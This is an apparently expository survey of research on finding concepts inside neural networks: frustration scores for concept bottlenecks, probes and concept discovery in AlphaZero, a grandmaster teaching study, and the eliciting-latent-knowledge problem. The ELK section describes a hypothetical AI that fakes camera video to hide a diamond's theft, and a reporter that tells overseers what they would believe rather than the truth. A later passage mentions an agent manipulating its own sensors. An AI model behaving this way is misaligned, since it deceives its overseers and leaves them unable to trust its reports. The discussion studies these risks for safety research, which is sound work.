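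The ordinary angle between two directions doesn't reflect which differences matter for the task, so the method needs a weighting of the kind the ugly duckling theorem requires. Parisini and colleagues train an unrestricted classifier on the same task, select inputs for which its prediction is fairly uncertain, and calculate how a small step in any direction changes that prediction. Two directions count as similar if steps along them tend to change the prediction in the same way.

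The similarity of a known direction q and a candidate d is qᵀFd divided by the product of their lengths, as measured with F. The matrix F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over the selected inputs, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and g is the gradient of the classifier's output. The factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to inputs with the least certain predictions.

For each pair of known concepts, the method picks the candidate that forms a frustrated triplet with them and has the strongest similarities to both. The pair's frustration is the product of those two similarities, ignoring the sign. The average over all pairs is a score between 0 and 1.

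With this weighting, if the classifier's output always rises fastest along the same line, only movement along that line counts, so each concept either raises or lowers the prediction. A pair of concepts gets a plus if both move the prediction the same way and a minus if they move it opposite ways. For any three concepts, the signs of the three pairs therefore multiply to a plus, and the score is zero no matter which concept is missing. The score can be above zero only if the line differs between inputs.

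### How a hidden concept affects accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also prove a formula for the best accuracy that the known concepts alone can achieve. They assume that all the concepts follow normal distributions, and that the outcome is "yes" whenever a weighted sum of the concepts, plus some random noise, is above zero. The best accuracy is then:

1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(S/R)

S is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts can predict, including whatever they reveal about the hidden ones. R is the variance of the rest.

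The simplest case has one known concept and one hidden concept, both with a weight of 1, and no noise. The known concept has a variance of 1, and so does the part of the hidden concept that the known one cannot predict. Let c be the covariance between the two concepts. Whenever the known concept rises by 1, the hidden concept changes by c on average, so the sum changes by 1 + c. This gives S = (1 + c)² and R = 1:

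| Covariance (c) | S | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 1 | 75% |

At −0.5, the hidden concept tends to cancel half the effect of the known one. At −1 it cancels all of it on average, and the known concept predicts no better than a coin toss, even though its weight in the outcome hasn't changed. A developer who scored features one at a time would discard the known concept. At −2 the hidden concept outweighs the known one, so the known one becomes a useful predictor again, but in reverse.

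Expanding the square gives S = 1 + 2c + c². The middle term is negative when the hidden concept works against the known one. The last term is never negative, because any correlation lets the known concept stand in for part of the hidden one. The sign test doesn't apply to this example because it needs two known concepts, but the same two terms appear in the general formula.

### The simulations

In the first simulation, Parisini and colleagues trained models to determine from a signal whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance. They ran the simulation 50 times for a flat Earth, where depth does not affect the distances to the poles, and 50 times for a round one. The frustration score averaged 0.126 on the flat Earth and 0.198 on the round one (p < 0.01). A score based on ordinary angles did not differ significantly between the two.

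The weighted score therefore separated the two worlds, but 0.126 is a high score for a world that should have no frustration. The round-Earth data also lack the pattern in the story. The simulation buries treasure at any depth from the surface to the centre with equal probability, and treasures near the centre are close to both poles. Under this procedure, the covariance between the distances to the two poles is 2/3 − π²/16, or about +0.05, and their correlation is about 0.14. Because depth is negatively correlated with each distance, the product of the three signs is positive. The higher score on the round Earth may come from some other difference between the worlds.

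A second set of simulations used 600 artificial data sets with 50 concepts each, of which the bottleneck knew between 10 and 40. Parisini and colleagues varied whether the hidden concepts were unrelated to the known ones, fitted the relations among them, or frustrated those relations:

| Hidden concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Unrestricted classifier | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.016 |
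| Related and consistent | 71.8% | 93.6% | 0.028 |
| Related and frustrating | 69.9% | 93.6% | 0.037 |

Frustrating concepts produced lower accuracy and higher scores than consistent ones (p < 0.0001 for both). But most of the fall in accuracy, and more than half of the rise in the score, also occurred with consistent concepts. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a hidden concept is frustrating rather than just correlated with the known ones.

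The formula does not explain the fall in accuracy. In the paper's supplementary results, the general version of the middle term did not change significantly and the last term rose in both related conditions, so the best achievable accuracy should usually have increased. The bottlenecks' errors in predicting the known concepts also grew at least nineteenfold on average, so poor training seems a likelier cause than a lower limit on accuracy.

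The scores are also hard to interpret. The outcome in these simulations depends on a weighted sum, so an ideal classifier's output would always rise fastest along the same line, and its score would be zero in all three conditions. The differences in the table must come from how the trained classifiers fell short of that ideal.

### Sarcasm, gulls and terns

Parisini and colleagues then tried the method on two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. The second was to tell gulls from terns, a related group of seabirds, in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern.

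For each task, they trained one bottleneck with the two known concepts and another with all three. They then compared the frustration between the original two:

| Task and measure | Two concepts | Three concepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: frustration | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 |
| Sarcasm: accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 0.058 |
| Gulls and terns: frustration | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 |
| Gulls and terns: accuracy | 63.9% | 75.5% | 0.097 |

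Frustration fell in both tasks once the bottleneck had the third concept, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is thin. Each comparison uses ten pairs of results, and 0.0488 is the largest p-value below 0.05 that the test can give with that many. The pairs are also not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their data, which can make a result look more certain than it is. In the sarcasm task, the average fall was about 0.04 but the typical fall was only 0.003, so a few large differences account for most of the average. The gains in accuracy look substantial but are not statistically significant.

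The researchers also picked each hidden concept in advance, from concepts they already had labels for, because it formed a frustrated triplet with the other two. They did not test a consistent or irrelevant third concept for comparison, so adding almost any concept might lower the score. In a real search, the method would return an unnamed direction from the sparse autoencoder, and a person would have to work out what it meant.

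Even if the score proves reliable, it can reveal only some missing concepts. A concept has to be present in the network's activations, affect the task, and be related to at least two known concepts. A missing concept unrelated to any known concept produces no frustrated triplet, but omitting it can still reduce accuracy. In the simulations with unrelated concepts, the bottleneck was 15 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted classifier, and comparing the two was enough to show that something was missing.

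## Chess concepts found in AlphaZero

In the frustration tests on sarcasm and seabirds, the researchers chose hidden concepts that already had names. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a harder case. It learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, so it may use concepts that nobody has named. Two overlapping groups of researchers have looked for concepts inside it. The first started from a list of human chess terms, and the second tried to search without one.

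AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

### Probes for named concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied only the network. They expressed each concept as a small program that calculates a number from a chess position. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose developers had written formulas for things such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. The researchers wrote another 116, including one for whether a player has both bishops.

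They then trained a simple predictor, called a probe, for each concept. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the concept. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero's network, and tested the probes on new positions.

A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to read off the board. To check this, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. In many cases these probes did poorly, while probes on the trained network did well. The network's only input is the position, so it can't add information about a concept, but it can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum is enough to recover the concept.

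Many human concepts became readable in this way, most of them after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's piece values also came close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought it had learned what the pieces were worth first and how to judge king safety later, which fits the measurements.

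In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues warned that people would struggle to understand faithful explanations of a network whose representations were nothing like human concepts. AlphaZero's representations clearly bear some resemblance to human concepts.

### What the probes could not find

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe to find it, so a successful probe shows that the network's activity contains that concept but not what else is there.

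Finding a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it. Probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer of its main body, and the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's judgement of a position.

Other results suggested that the list was incomplete. Accuracy typically rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers, and that later layers either selected moves or computed something not on the list. They also used a method that splits the network's activity into recurring patterns without relying on named concepts, but most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

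Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different chess network. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. Such a decline could mean that the network has stopped tracking the concept, or that it tracks a better version that no longer matches the human formula.

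One probe estimated Stockfish's overall score for a position. In 12 of its worst errors, the estimate was much more favourable to White than the real score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to, because another part of the program follows exchanges to the end. The label "overall score" was therefore a slightly poor fit for AlphaZero's network, and a person found out why by looking for what the errors had in common.

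### Candidates from rejected moves

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without naming them first. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activity, meaning a set of weights like a probe's, so the method can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

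The researchers first looked for layers that might contain something new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a set of positions from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set covered. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that proposes moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 5 and 3 percent make the layers reasonable places to search, but an extra direction may reflect only an unusual arrangement of pieces.

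Next, the researchers selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61 percent of the points against the other. The disagreements should therefore involve what AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The method looks for a direction along which the network's activity is at least as high in the preferred line as in a rejected one at every step. In this made-up example, the activity consists of only two numbers, A and B:

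| Step | A in chosen line | A in rejected line | B in chosen line | B in rejected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

B is higher in the chosen line at every step, so the direction "more B" is a candidate concept. "More A" is not, because A is higher only at the second step. The real method can combine many numbers but favours directions that use few. It can also reverse the comparison to look for something that is lower in the chosen line.

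Some candidates will pass by chance. The last layer of the network's main body produces 16,384 numbers for each position. If each number were equally likely to be higher in either line at every step, about 16 would pass ten comparisons. Schut and colleagues therefore add more rejected lines, which branch off from the preferred one at later moves, and then apply two filters.

### Tests for teachability and novelty

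The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers search for other positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. The student network is an earlier version of AlphaZero that plays reasonable chess but chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. The researchers train it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then test it on the rest.

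A weak player might improve after studying any good moves, so a comparison group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's prototypes than the students who had trained on prototypes. However, the prototype-trained students also did better on the random positions, so part of their advantage may be that prototypes are good teaching material in general.

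The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers try to reconstruct the concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from the main directions in human games. They keep the concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games has the smaller error, no matter how many directions are used.

Schut and colleagues report that the teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

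The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, not the concepts that AlphaZero and people have learned. It could therefore count an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but rarely get to play it, and could discard an idea that nobody has noticed if it occurs in positions that people often reach.

### The experiment with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all, and attempted about four puzzles per concept before the teaching and about four after it.

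The experiment had three phases:

1. The players chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down their reasoning.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

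| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct if the third phase had also contained 16 puzzles.)

All four players improved, but nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first player. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because the usual calculation across the 13 concepts would give at least 0.32. The average gain could still be significant with an error of that size,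 but a simple test comparing the eight improvements with the two declines gives p = 0.11.

### Learning or practice?

The players may have improved because they had become used to the task. By the third phase, they had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers, many of which broke ordinary rules of good play. A strong player could guess that the obvious move was probably wrong and look for a stranger one, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players always search for non-obvious ideas, so familiarity with the task should affect them less than weaker players.

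That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the paper reports no such group for the grandmasters. A future study could show half its players AlphaZero's answers to positions unrelated to the concepts, then test everyone on the same new puzzles. If both halves improved equally, the concepts would have made no difference.

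The third-phase puzzles were new, so the players couldn't have memorised the answers, but the concept applied in every puzzle. Someone who has acquired a concept should also recognise similar positions in which the plan fails, and the study didn't include any. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and call for a larger study. The result is weak evidence that the players learned 13 separate concepts, but better evidence that studying AlphaZero's choices can help even the best players predict them.

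### A pawn on h6

Two of the puzzles, both for the same concept, show how hard these ideas are to put into words. (Chess players name squares by column, from a to h, and row, from 1 to 8.)

In the first example, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it. The only apparent effect of the detour is that Black's pawn has moved. This matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. White is better after the exchange because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

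In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, it later sacrifices a pawn by advancing it to b4, close to White's own king, to gain space and open the position. The grandmaster, who had missed the idea, found the queen move useful but called the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

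Schut and colleagues write that the concept seems to use "tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and prophylactic goals". A prophylactic move prevents something the opponent wants to do. This description would fit many good moves and wouldn't help a player choose between g5 and e3. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

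Another concept is labeled "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

The researchers also mapped how the discovered concepts relate to named ones. They linked the concept behind the first two puzzles to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which gives some idea of what the concept involves but doesn't define it.

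### Whether ordinary chess terms are enough

A chess player could object that all these moves have ordinary descriptions: the bishop provokes a weakness, the queen is traded for two smaller pieces, and the pawn gains space. Schut and colleagues accept that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, but think a truly new concept may need a new word.

The objection is right that all the facts are available. A full record of a chess position lists the piece on every square, earlier positions, and details such as whether castling is still allowed, which is all the information AlphaZero's network receives. Any two inputs the network can tell apart therefore have different records (one may have a pawn on h6 where the other doesn't, for example), so the gap isn't aliasing. Whatever the network computes from the position could in principle be defined from the record, even if the definition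 were just an enormous list of positions.

A player deciding where to put a bishop needs a much shorter description of when provoking a pawn is worthwhile, and "provoke a weakness" is too broad. Chess notation records the necessary facts but has no convenient way to combine them. If AlphaZero's direction does represent a single concept, it combines these facts, but people have no short description of the result.

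The answer would be different if the list contained only broad terms such as material, space and king safety. Two positions could then score the same on every term but require different moves. This would be aliasing, although a player could tell the positions apart by looking at the board.

### Later work in chess, Go and mathematics

Research since 2025 has extended the search for concepts in several directions but has not repeated the grandmaster experiment. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. The network it studies plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A concept found in one kind of position may therefore not apply in another.

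Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, search for short descriptions that a fixed human vocabulary lacks. Their system, BinProp, prompts a language model to write "motifs", small programs that return true or false for a chess position. It keeps motifs that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and don't overlap too much with earlier motifs. To explain a move, it picks motifs that tend to be true after the engine's move and false after a weaker one. BinProp doesn't examine the engine's internal activity, so a good motif may not reflect how the engine chose the move.

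They tested each motif on 24 new positions in three groups of eight. One group followed the better move, another followed the weaker move, and the third followed the better move but included a later mistake that threw away the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The best results came from Anthropic's model Fable 5:

| How Fable 5 explained the moves | Average score |
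|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.1% |
| Commentary based on a fixed list of 21 chess concepts | 5.1% |
| Motifs discovered by BinProp | 29.6% |

The fixed list did little better than no list, but it was at a disadvantage because Fable 5 first had to translate the commentary into programs. Even BinProp's score is low; tossing a coin for each position would average about 35 percent. Real motifs can score lower than that because the test positions are so alike that a motif may be true of all or none of them, which gives a score of zero. Some of BinProp's advantage could therefore come from its motifs varying more between positions.

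Other evidence suggests that the scores reflect chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators with higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to those from direct prompting in 60 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the preference could be due to chance.

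The motifs are often long, and 19 of Fable 5's 20 combine several ideas. One can be true because of any one of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king, subject to further conditions. A rule like that may predict good positions without giving a player one idea to remember.

BinProp also improved the scores of all eight language models tested on Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. The best-known example of a machine idea that surprised experts is a Go move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing this "Move 37" at one in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of AI discoveries, credits the move with opening new strategies for players.

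*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an influence in professional games from 1980 to 2026. A Go engine was used to measure "strategic tension", which is high when one move can affect many unsettled parts of the board. Tension rose over the period and peaked between 2016 and 2019, and modern professionals were closer to the engines than their predecessors were.

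Simpler measures would have missed this change. The highest-tension group of engines plays farther from the previous move and touches enemy stones less often than professionals do, and since 2016 professionals have moved slightly away from these engines on both measures. But the rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs were improving around then. The historical record can't show whether players learned from those programs, from AlphaGo or from one another.

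*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that a chess player's concepts, like those in a chess program's network, stay fixed during a game, whereas a single mathematical problem may require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Its example is colouring, a concept missing from a vocabulary that described only where pieces were placed.

For example, one well-known puzzle is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after removing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. A solver who thinks only about placements could try arrangements for a very long time. The task is impossible because each domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The solver could have defined colour using the old vocabulary, since it depends only on whether a square's row and column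 numbers add up to an even or an odd number.

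## A guarded diamond and the mismatch between human and machine concepts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that has information its users cannot see, whereas a chess player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can look at the whole board. In the paper's thought experiment, an AI runs a building called the SmartVault and protects a diamond from thieves. The AI controls so many devices at once that people cannot follow most of its plans.

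The main part of the AI is a predictor. Given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions may make the video look good without protecting the diamond, for example by replacing it with a fake or feeding the camera an old recording.

To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to account for the trick, so something in its internal activity must reflect the theft. People could reject the bad plans if they could find out whether the diamond is still in the room. They can put that question into words, but they need a way to get the answer from the predictor's internal activity.

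### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious method is to train an extra part of the network, called a reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases they can't check.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator bases its answers on what the predictor's internal activity implies about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answers a person would reach from the video and the actions alone.

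| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it in the room? | Human simulator: is it in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples cover only the first two rows, because people would label the third one wrongly. Both reporters get a perfect score on those examples, so training could produce either. If the labels contain any human errors, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces them.

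The human simulator's phrase "in the room" fits poorly, like the household robot's "tidy". It means "a person would think the diamond is in the room", and no example that people can label correctly distinguishes that from the diamond actually being there.

### Two models that share only their observations

A more exact statement of the problem uses two models of the world. The person's model has a set of hidden states S, a probability P for each, and a function O that gives the video each state would produce. The AI's model has its own hidden states S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. The two models have only the possible videos in common.

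A direct translator needs a map c from S′ to S. It infers the AI's hidden state, uses c to find the matching human state, and reads the answer from that. A human simulator replaces c with an indirect route through the video:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

c\* takes the video that the AI's state s′ would produce and calculates how likely each human state is, given that video. Suppose a person thinks that on one night in a million, a thief steals the diamond and fakes the video perfectly. When this happens, c maps the AI's state to "stolen", while c\* gives "in the room" a probability of 99.9999 percent.

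Even a perfect c discards information. If the AI tracks bacteria and the person's model has only the word "sick", c maps every kind of infection to "sick". A direct translator's answers can therefore be completely honest and still omit a distinction that people have no word for. Cotra accepts this omission when it concerns how a theft is carried out. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, she expects a solution to cover thefts whose methods people can't comprehend, as long as they can understand the outcome.

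### Attempts to separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. They reject a method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. The rejections therefore show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not that real training would usually produce a human simulator.

Several of the methods try to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, deliberately fool other people, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best conclusions anyone could draw with human concepts. AI assistants could teach people new science, extending those concepts. But training a network may uncover useful regularities much faster than science can explain them, perhaps including a transistor quirk that lets a thief corrupt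 the camera's memory.

People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could use it to label only the video itself. The problem then becomes one of ontology mismatch.

Other methods penalise some feature of the human simulator. A penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping from the AI's concepts to human ones. But the mapping gets more complicated the more the AI's model of the world differs from the human's. A translator that has to get from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules to solid objects could end up more complicated than the simulator.

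*ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since only the direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a convincing video of one, but a bad reporter could get the same reward by adding random variation. The original report also suggests checking whether answers are consistent across similar situations, though a reporter could learn to look consistent too. In 2021, Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works in the worst case.

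### A question with no determinate answer

An AI that models the world as atoms may have no single variable for "the diamond is in the room". A translator could still determine whether the diamond is there by searching the room for a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, just as a person can work out whether the stairwell light is on from the positions of its switches. The definition of that arrangement would be long, but it would give a definite answer.

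In other cases, no definition is correct. Suppose the person's model has only two states, "in the room" and "not in the room", while the AI tracks every atom. A machine replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with identical carbon atoms, and the crystal never breaks or leaves its pedestal. A thief collects the original atoms and rebuilds the diamond in another city. (This is a version of the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are all eventually replaced.) Two rules for translating the AI's knowledge now disagree:

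| Situation | Rule 1: the diamond is wherever its original atoms are | Rule 2: the diamond is the object that stayed in one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room |
| A thief carries it away | Not in the room | Not in the room |
| The machine replaces every atom | Not in the room | In the room |

Both rules fit everything people have said about diamonds in ordinary situations. The person's model gives no reason to choose between them, because in that model the object is never separated from its atoms. More information about the vault wouldn't help, since the AI's model already includes the position of every atom. People would have to decide what they care about, and they might need two terms instead of one.

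*Constituting What Counts*, an abstract from a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a similar division of work. People would determine which lasting objects exist, and machines would infer what happens to them. People would then decide what counts as the diamond, but they would still have to learn that the question had come up.

Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside. In their "narrow" version of the problem, a reporter fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question. They argue that this may be enough to use AI safely. They also think a clean mismatch, such as an AI that thinks in atoms or vibrating strings, is unlikely. They worry more about messy internal processes that people wouldn't recognise as concepts, and point out that much of what happens inside large language models already looks like this.

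### De Blanc's map between an old model and a new one

The same problem can arise when a single agent replaces its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal no longer has an obvious meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis.

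One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent senses, because the set of possible sensor readings doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its sensors instead.

He proposes a map from each state of the new model to the states of the old one, so that the agent can use its old goal to evaluate its new states. The map may match a new state to several old ones, each with a probability. A second map goes from the old states to the new ones. A search program adjusts both maps so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, predicting the same sensor readings and results of every action.

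In his example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells, and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map the program found was:

| Cell in the new model | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
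| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ends of the corridor match, so the agent still goes to the right end. This is sensible, but the goal happened to involve a state with a clear counterpart. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the map would assign a value of 1 to new cell 2 and about 0.5 to the middle cell.

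An agent in the middle cell knows exactly where it is, and the 0.5 reflects only the lack of a matching old cell. If the agent reported a 50 percent chance of being in cell 2, though, a listener would probably think it was lost.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search also got stuck on several inferior maps, and the table shows the best map from ten runs.

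The method might also make the human simulator's mistake, because it matches states partly by their sensor readings. If the old model has no state for a faked video, the map would probably match a theft hidden behind a perfect recording to "in the room", because the theft produces the readings that the old model predicts for that state.

### The case that capable minds share concepts

A large mismatch may never arise if any capable learner ends up with roughly the same useful concepts. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) suggests that most high-level human concepts are "natural" in this sense, because most details of a system have no effect far away from it. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room can usually ignore everything except a few quantities such as its temperature. Any learner making predictions would benefit from noticing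 the same quantities.

He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the natural concepts in any environment. With such a tool, people could learn which concepts their vocabulary lacks without guessing them first.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two observable things, and that each agent's hidden variables explain all of the connection between the two. The guarantee then holds exactly when the first agent's concept meets two conditions:

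1. Once its value is known, one observable thing says nothing further about the other.
2. Its value can be worked out from either thing alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of the gas. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact arrangement of molecules in one part gives no further information about the arrangement in the other.

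The theorem gives an exact answer to a question people usually discuss vaguely, and a version of it tolerates small errors. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that concepts of this kind don't always exist. "The diamond is in the room" can fail the second condition. Suppose the two observables are the video and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If a thief fakes the video, only the scale can reveal the theft.

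They also offer everyday evidence for shared concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable way of grouping things. Babies must therefore rule out most possible meanings before they hear the word.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

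The main test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten others it represents as most similar, and a language model does the same with the captions. The score is the share of the ten that both models choose, averaged over all the pictures. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, even though neither kind had to learn from the other's data.

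Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than work for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show that word patterns in text and colour patterns in images produce roughly the same arrangement of colours, which resembles the one people perceive.

If they are right, the map c between human and machine concepts could be short, and a direct translator would be easier to learn. But their mathematical argument assumes that every event produces a distinct observation. A camera that shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or stolen breaks this assumption. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover observations that lose information, and that special-purpose systems may not converge. The highest agreement in their test was only 0.16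 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly agree that networks share something, but disagree about how much. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to.

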